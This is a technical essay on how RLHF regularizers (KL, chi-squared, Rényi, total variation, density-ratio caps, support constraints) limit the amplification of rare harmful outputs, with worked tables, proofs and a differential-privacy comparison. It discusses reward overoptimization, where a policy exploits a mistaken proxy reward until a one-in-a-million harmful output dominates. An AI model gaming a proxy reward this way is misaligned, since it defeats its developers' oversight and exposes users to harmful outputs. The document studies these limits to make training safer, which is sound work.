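# Limits on low-probability outputs: KL regularization compared with chi-squared, Rényi, total variation, density-ratio and support constraints

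## Reference policies, density ratios and ways to measure distance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its outputs. Developers start with a model that already writes acceptable text, sample several outputs from it for each prompt, and ask people which one is best. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly under the reward model. The model being adjusted is called a policy, and it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y for each prompt x. The starting model is called the reference policy, π_ref.

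The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward that the designers care about but cannot measure directly. It is reliable only for some outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained reward models for two text-continuation tasks on 5,000 human comparisons each, with four continuations per comparison, or 20,000 texts per task. If the reference policy produces some kind of output once in 100,000 tries, those 20,000 texts most likely contain no example of it, and the score the reward model gives it is a guess.

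Optimizing against a reward model favors outputs whose reward the model overestimates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimized summarizing policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less and less, until higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. This is overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that the true reward could be measured at every stage. The true reward rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, and later fell. Fitting the reward model more carefully to the same data does not obviously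 help, because the data do not show how people would have judged outputs they never saw, as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out.

So developers optimize the proxy reward but hold the policy near the reference, where the reward model has seen examples.

### The RLHF objective

The standard way to do this is to choose the policy π that maximizes

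E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, and E is the average over prompts and the outputs that π produces for them. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times this logarithm from the reward of each sampled output.

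The coefficient β sets how much extra proxy reward is needed to justify one more nat of divergence from the reference. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that as β shrinks towards zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that have nonzero probability under the reference.

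The KL term also preserves variety in the policy's outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even when the reward is perfect. A measure of distance can be good at preserving variety but poor at keeping a rare harmful output rare, so the two functions are worth considering separately.

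Some researchers doubt that distance is the right thing to control. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL term a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a wrong proxy without repairing the proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. Both points seem right, and both are reasons to choose the measure carefully, because a good one would block dangerous changes while still allowing useful ones.

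### Six ways to limit a density ratio

The quantity inside the logarithm, w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), is the density ratio. It is the factor by which optimization has changed the probability of output y, so a ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio for a whole text response is the product of the ratios for its tokens (the word fragments that a model emits one at a time), so small changes compound. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the response becomes about 131 times as likely.

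Every constraint in this literature limits w. They differ in how they boil its many values, one per output, down to a single number.

- KL divergence is the average of log w under π.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes it as the variance of the density ratio. It also equals the average of w under π, minus 1. That average of w is the coverage coefficient, which Huang and colleagues use to express how well data from the reference policy cover π. (Their chi-squared carries an extra factor of ½.)
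- Rényi divergence of order α is the logarithm of the reference-average of w^α, divided by α − 1. The survey by van Erven and Harremoës (2012), *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collects its properties: it tends to KL as α tends to 1, it equals log(1 + chi-squared) at order 2, and it never decreases as α grows.
- Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest w over all outputs, and the limit of Rényi divergence as α tends to infinity. A density-ratio cap, the rule that no output may become more than c times as likely, is the same as a max-divergence of at most log c.
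- Total variation is the total probability that has moved: half the sum of the absolute changes. It equals the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any one event.
- A support constraint forbids outputs to which the reference gives zero probability, or probability below some threshold, and limits nothing else.

KL, chi-squared and total variation are all f-divergences. Each is the average, under the reference policy, of a convex function f(w): w log w for KL, (w − 1)² for chi-squared and ½|w − 1| for total variation. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies the RLHF objective with a general f-divergence in place of KL. For rare outputs, the important property of f is how fast it grows when w is large, and w log w grows only a little faster than w.

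### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, of which A and B are acceptable and C is harmful. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Consider three policies that optimization might produce. The "reweighted" policy moves 0.099 of probability from A to B. The "amplified" policy moves the same amount from A to C, which makes the harmful output 100 times as likely. The "narrowed" policy never produces B and keeps A and C in their reference proportions, so the probability of C rises only to about 0.002.

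| | Reweighted | Amplified | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.401, 0.598, 0.001 | 0.401, 0.499, 0.100 | 0.998, 0, 0.002 |
| Density ratios of A, B, C | 0.80, 1.20, 1 | 0.80, 1, 100 | 2.00, 0, 2.00 |
| KL(π‖π_ref), nats | 0.020 | 0.372 | 0.691 |
| Chi-squared | 0.039 | 9.82 | 0.996 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.038 | 2.38 | 0.691 |
| Rényi, order 3 | 0.056 | 3.45 | 0.691 |
| Max-divergence | 0.181 | 4.61 | 0.691 |
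| Total variation | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.499 |
| Support constraint (zero probability) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| KL(π_ref‖π), nats | 0.020 | 0.106 | infinite |

For example, the amplified policy's KL divergence is 0.401 · log 0.802 + 0.499 · log 1 + 0.1 · log 100, or −0.088 + 0 + 0.461. Its chi-squared divergence is 0.5 · (−0.198)² + 0 + 0.001 · 99², or 0.02 + 9.80.

Surprisingly, KL divergence places the narrowed policy, which has only stopped giving one of two good answers, almost twice as far from the reference as the amplified policy, which produces the harmful output one time in ten. A KL budget of 0.5 nats would admit the amplified policy and exclude the narrowed one. A chi-squared budget of 1 or a density-ratio cap of 10 would do the reverse. Total variation is the same for the reweighted and amplified policies because both moved the same amount of probability.

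The KL, Rényi and max-divergences of the narrowed policy from the reference are all equal because its density ratio is the same for every output it still produces. Van Erven and Harremoës show that this holds whenever a policy is the reference conditioned on some event. A quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction of the reference policy as ranked by the proxy reward, has this form.

If the reference instead gives C a probability of one in a million, and the amplified policy still produces it with probability 0.1, again at A's expense, the KL divergence rises from 0.37 to 1.06 nats and chi-squared rises from 9.8 to about 10,000. Total variation hardly changes. If the reference gave C exactly zero probability, KL, chi-squared, max-divergence and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 would be infinite, and the support constraint would exclude the amplified policy. Total variation would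 still be 0.1. A stricter support constraint, with a threshold of 0.01, would forbid C in the original example too, although the reference sometimes produces it.

### The two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the last row of the table gives the reverse direction, KL(π_ref‖π), which is the average of log(π_ref/π) over outputs of the reference policy. It is infinite for the narrowed policy, because the reference often produces B and the narrowed policy never does. For the amplified policy it is only 0.106. The harmful output C contributes a negative term (0.001 · log 0.01, about −0.005), so the divergence is positive only because A lost probability. If the reference probability of C were one in a million, the divergence would still be only 0.112. Limiting KL in this direction helps keep the policy from losing outputs that the reference produces, but it does almost nothing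 to stop a rare output from becoming common.

The two directions are easy to confuse because both are widely used and writers disagree about their names. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) and its successor, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), put the old policy first, meaning the version before the latest update, so it changes throughout training. RLHF puts the new policy first and compares it with a fixed reference. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on language-model training, follows the usual RLHF convention and calls KL(π‖π_ref) "reverse" KL, while Russo calls the same quantity "forward". A safe way to tell the directions apart is to check which policy supplies the samples for the average. In RLHF it is the optimized policy, which is convenient because training already samples from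 it, and one only has to compute each sample's probability under both models.

### Penalties and constraints

The RLHF objective above penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy. The alternative is to constrain it by maximizing the proxy reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K, for some budget K. The two are closely related in theory, because a policy that is optimal under the penalty is also optimal under a constraint whose budget equals that policy's KL divergence.

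A constraint keeps the distance from the reference policy at or below K however high the proxy reward is, whereas under a penalty the distance depends on the reward. The reference policy has zero penalty, so the optimal policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference must be at least as large as its penalty. Its KL divergence is therefore at most that gain divided by β. This is a weak limit if the proxy can be badly wrong. In the example, the amplified policy has a higher penalized objective than the reference once the proxy scores C higher than A by about 3.8β.

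Penalties and constraints also differ in practice. Schulman and colleagues note that a single value of β rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. They therefore used a controller that compares the measured KL with a target after each step and raises or lowers β by at most 2%. With this adjustment, the penalty works roughly as a constraint.

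*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties the size of the budget to the amount of preference data. In its model, with M human comparisons and a budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows like the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies fit this form closely. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since distance beyond that brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. But the model draws true rewards from a normal distribution, so it contains no outputs that are both very rare and catastrophically bad. It can therefore guide how much distance is useful, but not how much is safe.

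The penalty and the constraint both usually average the divergence over prompts. An average of 1 nat can therefore mean 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest. The theory in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* limits the largest divergence over all situations, but its algorithm limits the average instead because the average is easier to handle. Performance in its experiments was similar either way, which is reassuring about typical performance but provides little evidence about rare prompts.

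### How likely can a rare harmful output become?

Gao and colleagues remark that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour within a small KL budget. The amplified policy results from such a change, and it could serve as a common basis for comparing all of these measures.

Harm usually comes from a whole class of outputs, such as every text that contains working instructions for a weapon, rather than from one exact string. Sorting all outputs into "harmful" and "other" and comparing only the total probabilities of the two groups cannot increase any of these divergences. In the example, merging A and B lowers the amplified policy's KL divergence from 0.372 to 0.367. Any limit on the full policy therefore also applies to the two totals. The question is then how large a probability the optimized policy can give to harmful outputs while staying within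 the limit, if the reference policy produces them with probability q.

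## Proved limits on how likely a rare output can become

Call the whole class of harmful outputs an event, with probability q under the reference policy and p under the optimized one. Each constraint permits some largest value of p, which depends only on q and on the budget. (Where a budget averages over prompts, p and q are averages over prompts as well.)

### The worst policy within a budget

Statisticians who study storms, floods and insurance losses have already solved this problem. They fit a model to historical data, suspect that it is somewhat wrong, and ask how likely an extreme event could be under any distribution within a given divergence of the model. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives the answer for KL and Rényi divergence, and *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner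 and Engelke, 2021) gives it for a broad class of f-divergences. In both papers, the distribution that makes the event most likely raises its probability from q under the model to p, with a density ratio of p/q everywhere inside the event and (1 − p)/(1 − q) everywhere outside it.

Among all policies that give the event a total probability of p, the two-ratio policy has the smallest divergence from the reference. Merging outputs into "event" and "everything else" cannot, as already noted, increase a policy's divergence, and it leaves the two-ratio policy's divergence unchanged because the ratio is already constant within each group. After merging, all these policies have the same divergence, the one between (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q). The exact limit is therefore the p at which this divergence equals the budget.

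### The limit under each constraint

Under a KL budget of K nats, the limit is the p that solves

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = K

This equation has no simple solution, but it yields a simple upper bound. Expand the logarithms. The terms p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p) never fall below −log 2, and −(1 − p) · log(1 − q) is never negative. The only other term is p · log(1/q), so

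p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/q)

The event's rarity affects the KL divergence only through its logarithm, because the first term of the equation is log(p/q) multiplied by p, the probability that the policy produces the event. Even if the policy makes the event a million times more likely, log(p/q) is only 13.8 nats.

If an event has probability q under the reference, the smallest KL divergence that lets a policy produce it every time is log(1/q) nats. A budget of K nats therefore places no limit on events with a reference probability of e^(−K) or more. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained language models with budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation. A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always show a behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats allows the same for a behaviour that it shows once in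 485 million.

For chi-squared divergence, the event contributes (p − q)²/q and everything else contributes (p − q)²/(1 − q). The sum is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), and setting it equal to a budget C gives the exact limit:

p = q + √(C · q(1 − q))

For a rare event, the limit is close to √(C · q). If q falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of about 10.

A Rényi budget of D at order α (above 1) requires that the reference-average of the density ratio to the power α be at most e^((α−1)D). The event alone contributes p^α · q^(1−α) to this average. Dropping the contribution of everything else leaves an inequality that rearranges to

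p ≤ (q · e^D)^((α−1)/α)

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves the same bound in a different way, using Hölder's inequality, and points out where it is loose. If D is zero, the two policies are identical and p must equal q, but at order 2 the formula allows a probability of one in a million to rise to one in a thousand. The bound is also loose at orders close to 1, where the exponent approaches zero. With D = log 100 and q equal to one in a million, the formula gives 0.43 at order 1.1, while the exact two-group calculation gives 0.25. For orders of 2 and above and budgets of a few nats, the error is negligible.

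A density-ratio cap of c gives p ≤ cq, because an event's probability cannot grow by a larger factor than that of its fastest-growing output. When cq is at most 1, a policy can reach this limit by multiplying the probability of every output in the event by c. Conversely, van Erven and Harremoës prove that the largest density ratio over single outputs equals the largest value of p/q over all events. Guaranteeing that no event becomes more than c times as likely is therefore equivalent to imposing a cap of c, and no looser constraint can guarantee it.

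If total variation is at most δ, then p ≤ q + δ, because total variation is defined as the largest change in the probability of any event. Moving δ of probability from outside the event to inside it reaches this limit. When q is zero, p can still be as large as δ, so the optimized policy may do things that the reference never does, whereas any finite budget for the other divergences keeps p at zero. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation for this reason. They also prove that a policy optimized under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward, which are the actions a designer has most reason to distrust.

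A support constraint also gives p = 0 when q = 0, but it allows p = 1 once the outputs in the event pass the threshold.

### A worked comparison

Comparing these limits requires a budget for each constraint, and a fair starting point is to make each budget just large enough to allow the same policy. The policy used here is a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the reference policy. Its density ratio is 100 for the outputs it keeps and 0 for the rest. Its KL divergence and its Rényi divergence at every order are log 100, or about 4.61 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is 0.01 · 99² + 0.99 · 1 = 99, and its total variation is 0.99. The table lists the largest probability that an event can reach under each constraint with exactly that budget, using the exact two-group calculation.

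| Constraint | Budget | q = one in a thousand | q = one in a million | q = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| KL | 4.61 nats | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 4.61 | 0.45 | 0.043 | 0.0043 |
| Chi-squared (same as Rényi, order 2) | 99 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.00031 |
| Rényi, order 4 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 0.0010 | 0.0000056 |
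| Density-ratio cap | 100 | 0.10 | 0.00010 | 0.00000010 |

The KL entry for one in a million can be checked by hand. A policy that produces the event with probability 0.381 makes it 381,000 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 381,000 is 12.85, and 0.381 times 12.85 is 4.90. The other outputs contribute 0.619 · log 0.619, or −0.30, so the total is 4.60 nats, which matches the budget apart from rounding. The simple bound (K + log 2)/log(1/q) gives 0.383, which is only slightly looser.

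The quantilizer produces a one-in-a-million event with probability at most 0.0001. Another policy with exactly the same KL divergence, 4.61 nats, produces it 38% of the time. A developer who measures only the KL divergence after training cannot tell which of the two policies they have.

### What the ordering shows

The further down the table a constraint is, the more its limit falls when the reference policy makes an output rarer. Suppose that developers reduce the reference probability of some harmful behaviour from one in a million to one in a billion, perhaps by filtering the training data. The worst-case probability then falls by the same factor of 1,000 under the cap, by a factor of about 32 under chi-squared, and only from 38% to 25% under KL. Halving the limit under a KL budget requires roughly squaring q, which here means reducing it from one in a million to one in a trillion.

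Cohen and colleagues write that when very bad outcomes are unlikely under the reference, the KL penalty "ensures they remain very unlikely". This is too strong for the budgets they use, and even for much smaller ones. With a budget of one nat, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 9.5%. To guarantee that an event stays below one in a thousand with that budget, its reference probability would have to be below about 10^(−438). A particular long text can be that improbable, but the guarantee would require the total probability of all harmful texts to be that low. Cohen and colleagues are right that KL does better here than total variation, but in the table KL still allows 38%, compared with 99% for total variation.

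Birghila and colleagues give a general rule that also covers divergences outside the table. When an event is very rare, nearly all of the divergence comes from the event itself, which contributes q · f(p/q). The largest possible p is therefore roughly the value at which this term equals the budget. If f(w) grows like w^α, with α above 1, this limit shrinks like q^((α−1)/α) as q falls. If f(w) is w log w, as for KL, it shrinks like 1/log(1/q).

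If f grows only in proportion to w, the limit never shrinks to zero, however rare the event. Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence both have this defect. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of KL that sums each policy's KL divergence from the average of the two. Keeping it within 0.1 nats still lets an event of any rarity reach a probability of about 14%. Anyone replacing KL in the RLHF objective with another f-divergence can check how its f grows before running experiments.

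These limits apply to one event at a time, but under KL a single policy can come fairly close to them for many events at once. Blanchet and Murthy consider a series of increasingly extreme events, such as wind speeds above a rising threshold. Within any KL budget, they find a single distribution under which the probability of these events falls only as fast as 1/(log(1/q))², up to a constant. If losses have no upper bound, the worst-case average loss can therefore be infinite. For Rényi divergence of any order above 1, the worst-case tail still falls as a power of q when the reference tail does, but the power is smaller.

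### What the ordering does not show

The budgets in the table are in different units and were matched using a policy that makes a moderate change to common outputs, so the table does not show that KL is always the looser constraint.

The ordering reverses if the budgets must instead admit a policy that raises one output from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. The density-ratio cap would then have to be a billion and the chi-squared budget about a million, and neither would meaningfully limit the probability of a one-in-a-million event. The KL budget would be only 0.02 nats, which would hold the same event below 0.3%.

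For any fixed budgets, once q is small enough, the density-ratio cap is stricter than chi-squared, chi-squared is stricter than KL, and KL is stricter than total variation. How small q must be depends on the budgets.

A small enough KL budget can therefore also limit the probability of a given event as strictly as one likes. When p is small but much larger than q, raising the event's probability from q to p requires a KL divergence of about p · (log(p/q) − 1). A budget of 0.00036 nats therefore keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about one in 10,000, which matches the cap of 100.

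A KL limit can hold down rare outputs, but only with a budget so small that it also blocks nearly all useful change. Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës review, bounds total variation by √(K/2). With a budget of K = 0.00036, a policy can move only 1.3% of its probability in total, whereas the top-1% quantilizer moves 99%. Even the harmless reweighted policy in the earlier example, which only shifted some probability from one good answer to another, used 0.020 nats, more than 50 times this budget.

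### How the divergences are ordered

For any one policy, the divergences themselves always fall in the same order:

KL ≤ log(1 + chi-squared) ≤ max-divergence

KL divergence is the average of log w under the optimized policy, where w is the density ratio. The left-hand inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of w under the optimized policy is 1 + chi-squared. The right-hand inequality holds because the average of w never exceeds its largest value.

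Both inequalities are cases of the rule that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases. Van Erven and Harremoës also prove that, provided the divergences are finite, they are equal at all orders only for policies that condition the reference on some event, as the quantilizer does. For every other policy, the KL divergence is strictly smaller than the divergences of higher order.

A cap of c therefore guarantees a KL divergence of at most log c and a chi-squared divergence of at most c − 1. The reverse implications do not hold. Huang and colleagues make this point about KL and chi-squared, and van Erven and Harremoës give an extreme case. Their reference is a standard normal distribution, and the other distribution has density e^(−2|x|), which falls off more slowly far from zero. The KL divergence between them is finite, but the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above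 1. The density ratio grows without limit far from zero, but KL averages its logarithm, and that average stays finite because outcomes that far out are rare. Raising the ratio to any power above 1 outweighs their rarity.

This is also why a training run can report a small and steady KL divergence while its chi-squared divergence is enormous.

### The same guarantees in differential privacy

Privacy researchers needed limits of this kind before language-model developers did. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The publishing algorithm adds random noise, so its output has a probability distribution. The standard requires that, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, no set of outputs be more than e^ε times as likely under one as under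 the other. Mironov notes that this is the same as limiting max-divergence to ε.

Mironov explains the benefit through what he calls the "bad outcomes" guarantee. If a person fears some consequence of allowing her record into the database, ε-differential privacy ensures that taking part multiplies the probability of that consequence by at most e^ε. The bound holds even if she never says which outcome she fears and the researchers never thought of it.

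A density-ratio cap gives the same guarantee about training. The reference policy takes the place of the database without her record, the optimized policy takes the place of the database with it, and c takes the place of e^ε. The guarantee covers all events, which is valuable because developers rarely have a complete list of harmful outputs. Unlike differential privacy, the cap does not prevent outcomes from becoming much less likely. Developers would not want it to, because training should be able to eliminate bad outputs altogether.

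Strict differential privacy is often too demanding. The most common noise is normally distributed, and the density ratio between a normal distribution and a shifted copy of it grows without limit in the tails. No finite ε can bound that ratio, even though outputs there almost never occur. A density-ratio cap on a language model has the same problem, because one obscure text with a very large ratio violates it even if the text's total probability is negligible.

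Privacy researchers have relaxed the standard in two main ways. One is to add a small allowance δ, so that the requirement becomes p ≤ e^ε · q + δ. This combines a cap on p/q with something like a total variation limit, and it has the same weakness as total variation. For any event much rarer than δ, the bound is almost entirely δ, and an outcome that was impossible under q can have probability δ under p. The relaxation is therefore poorly suited to limiting rare catastrophic outputs. Mironov notes that it permits a complete loss of privacy with probability δ.

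The other relaxation, proposed by Mironov, limits the Rényi divergence at some order α instead of the max-divergence. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, added to a statistic that one person can change by at most 1, this divergence is at most α/(2σ²), which is finite at every finite order. Rényi limits also add up when an algorithm runs many times.

Raising the order of the Rényi divergence from 1 to infinity thus moves the constraint from an average toward a worst case. In *Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy* (2019), an infinite order gives the standard definition of differential privacy, and order 1 gives a version called KL differential privacy. Standard RLHF uses KL, which gives the weakest protection for rare events in this range.

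At Rényi orders between 1 (KL) and infinity (a density-ratio cap), rarer events can increase by a larger factor. Mironov gives an example with a Rényi divergence of at most 0.1 at order 10. An event with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.586, an increase of 17%. An event with probability 0.001 can slightly more than double, and a one-in-a-million event can become 4.4 times as likely. Capping the log density ratio at 0.1 would limit all three increases to 10.5%.

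Mironov also proves a result that makes Rényi limits easier to interpret. For any threshold δ, an event either has a probability of at most δ under the optimized policy or has grown in probability by a factor of at most e^D · (1/δ)^(1/(α−1)). With the order-4 budget from the table, any event that the optimized policy produces more often than once in a thousand outputs (δ = 0.001) has become at most 1,000 times as likely as it was. Under a KL budget of the same size, such an event could become 381,000 times as likely.

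According to Mironov, users of a Rényi guarantee must estimate the baseline risk before they can judge whether the increase is tolerable. This is a serious difficulty for language models, because the events that matter most may be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples from the reference policy. With a density-ratio cap of c, a developer who does not know the baseline probability q still knows that optimization has multiplied it by at most c.

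## The optimal policy under each penalty

A limit on p describes the worst policy that a budget allows, but developers train for the policy with the highest proxy reward after the penalty. For most divergences, that policy has a simple formula. It shows how much an output's probability rises with each unit of extra reward, and therefore how much damage one mistaken reward can do.

### Deriving the formulas

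Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the proxy reward of output y and w(y) its density ratio. Suppose the penalty is β times an f-divergence, the reference-average of f(w). When a policy moves a little probability onto y, its expected reward rises at the rate r(y) and its penalty at the rate β · f′(w(y)), where f′ is the derivative of f. At the optimum no such move can help, so the difference between the two rates must be the same for every output that the policy still produces. Calling this common value λ gives

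r(y) − λ = β · f′(w(y))

The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 determines λ. Adding a constant to every reward shifts λ by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged, as *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* notes. The policy depends on the rewards only through their differences divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

For KL, f(w) is w log w and f′(w) is log w + 1. Solving for the density ratio w gives exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Increasing the reward by β multiplies the density ratio by e, about 2.7.

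For half the chi-squared divergence, f(w) is ½(w − 1)² and f′(w) is w − 1. The optimal density ratio is 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β, or zero where that expression is negative. Where the ratio is positive, each additional β of reward adds 1 to it. If the ratio is positive for every output, λ is the mean reward of the reference policy. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, derive the formula for the full chi-squared divergence, where 2β replaces β.

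The chi-squared penalty can reduce an output's probability to zero because its f′ is finite at zero, so a low enough reward outweighs the resulting increase in the penalty. The f′ of KL falls to minus infinity at zero, so every output that the reference produces keeps some probability. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves this criterion for a general class of penalties.

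A density-ratio cap has no useful derivative, but its optimum is easy to find directly. The optimal policy raises the highest-scoring outputs to the cap first, so outputs above some reward threshold get a ratio of c, outputs below it get zero, and outputs exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability. This policy is a quantilizer that keeps the top 1/c of the reference distribution, ranked by reward, and it has its own optimality theorem. Only the ranking of outputs matters, so a mistaken reward of 1,000 does no more damage than a mistaken reward of 1, provided both put the output at the top.

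Under total variation, moving probability from one output to another increases the penalty by β per unit, however much the policy has already moved. A move improves the objective whenever the gap in reward is larger than β, and moving probability to the output with the highest reward is always best. The optimal policy therefore moves all the probability from outputs whose reward is more than β below the maximum to the output with the highest reward, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

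These formulas differ much less when the policy changes only slightly. Near w = 1 every smooth f is close to a parabola, so for large β all such penalties lead to the chi-squared formula, as *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) points out. An output whose reward is 0.1β above average gets a ratio of about 1.105 under KL and 1.1 under half chi-squared. The choice of penalty matters for outputs whose reward is many times β above the rest, and mistaken rewards can easily be that large.

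### One mistaken reward

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and nearly everything the reference policy produces has reward 0. One output, with a reference probability of one in a million, has a proxy reward of 1 by mistake. The table gives the probability of that output under the optimal policy for each penalty. The table also includes KL in the opposite direction and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* covers.

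| Penalty | Density ratio at the optimum | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if negative | 11 in a million | 21 in a million |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | exp(r/β)/Z | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | β/(λ − r) | 90% | 95% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2·exp((λ − r)/β) − 1) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Total variation | above 1 only for the top-scoring output | 100% | 100% |

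The KL entries are easy to check. At β = 0.1, the mistaken output has a weight of exp(10)/1,000,000, or 0.022, and all other outputs combined have a weight of almost exactly 1. At β = 0.05, the mistaken output's weight is exp(20)/1,000,000, or 485, and the combined weight of the others is still 1. Under the chi-squared penalty, λ is almost zero, so the ratio is 1 + 1/β.

Under the KL penalty, the output abruptly becomes dominant as β falls. Its log-odds are 1/β − 13.8, so it reaches even odds at β = 0.072. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the policy's KL divergence from 0.19 to 13.8 nats. Under the half chi-squared penalty, the output reaches even odds only when β falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

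Cohen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a language model with a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the model found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty had little effect, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the model never learned anything. They replaced the fixed penalty with a policy that enforces a KL budget directly. Their results fit the formula, although a trained policy can fall well short of the optimum because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model samples.

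Latham and Moharrami give the optimum for a family of power divergences between KL and chi-squared. For order α above 1, the ratio is 1 + (α − 1)(r − λ)/β raised to the power 1/(α − 1), again with a cut-off at zero. Order 2 is half chi-squared, and KL is the limit as α tends to 1. At β = 0.1, the mistaken output becomes about 22,000 times as likely under KL but about 1,000 times as likely at order 1.1, so a small step away from KL removes much of the amplification. The factor falls to 150 at order 1.25, 36 at order 1.5 and 11 at order 2.

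The Jensen–Shannon divergence meets all the conditions for an explicit formula in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, unlike chi-squared and total variation, but it is a poor choice for controlling rare outputs. Even at β = 1, where the penalty coefficient equals the range of rewards, the mistaken output has a probability of about 42%, and making it rarer under the reference does not help. KL at β = 1 would keep that probability below three in a million.

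### What a bounded reward guarantees

Huang and colleagues derive a general bound from the contrast between KL and chi-squared. Their penalty, mixed chi-squared, is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which their training algorithm, χPO, needs to compute rewards from density ratios. Under this penalty, the optimal density ratio grows roughly linearly with reward when reward is high and shrinks roughly exponentially as reward falls when it is low.

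Their Proposition 4.2 assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Under the mixed penalty, the density ratio of every output is then at most about 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, the upper bound is about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.01, these upper bounds are about 101 and 10^43. Under both penalties, the density ratio is at least about exp(−R/β).

The proof of the upper bound is short. Under the mixed penalty the first-order condition becomes

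r(y) = β · (w(y) + log w(y)) + Z

where Z is a new constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Average both sides over the reference policy. The average of r is at least 0, the average of w is 1, and the average of log w is never positive, so Z is at least −β. Since r(y) is at most R, it follows that w + log w is at most 1 + R/β for every output. If w is above 1 its logarithm is positive, so w itself must be below 1 + R/β. If w is 1 or less, it is below the bound anyway.

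This limit on the density ratio is a property of the optimal policy under a fixed β and a bounded reward. A chi-squared constraint by itself does not cap individual density ratios. Suppose developers in the example replace the penalty with the chi-squared budget of 99 from the earlier comparison. Only the mistaken output earns any reward, so the optimal policy uses the whole budget to raise that output's probability to the 1% limit calculated in that comparison, a density ratio of about 10,000.

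Proposition 4.2 still holds for these policies but no longer constrains them much. The budget of 99 corresponds to a penalty with β near 0.0001, which makes the bound, 1 + R/β, about 10,000. A controller that adjusts β to reach a target divergence, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used with KL, would also weaken the bound whenever it lowered β.

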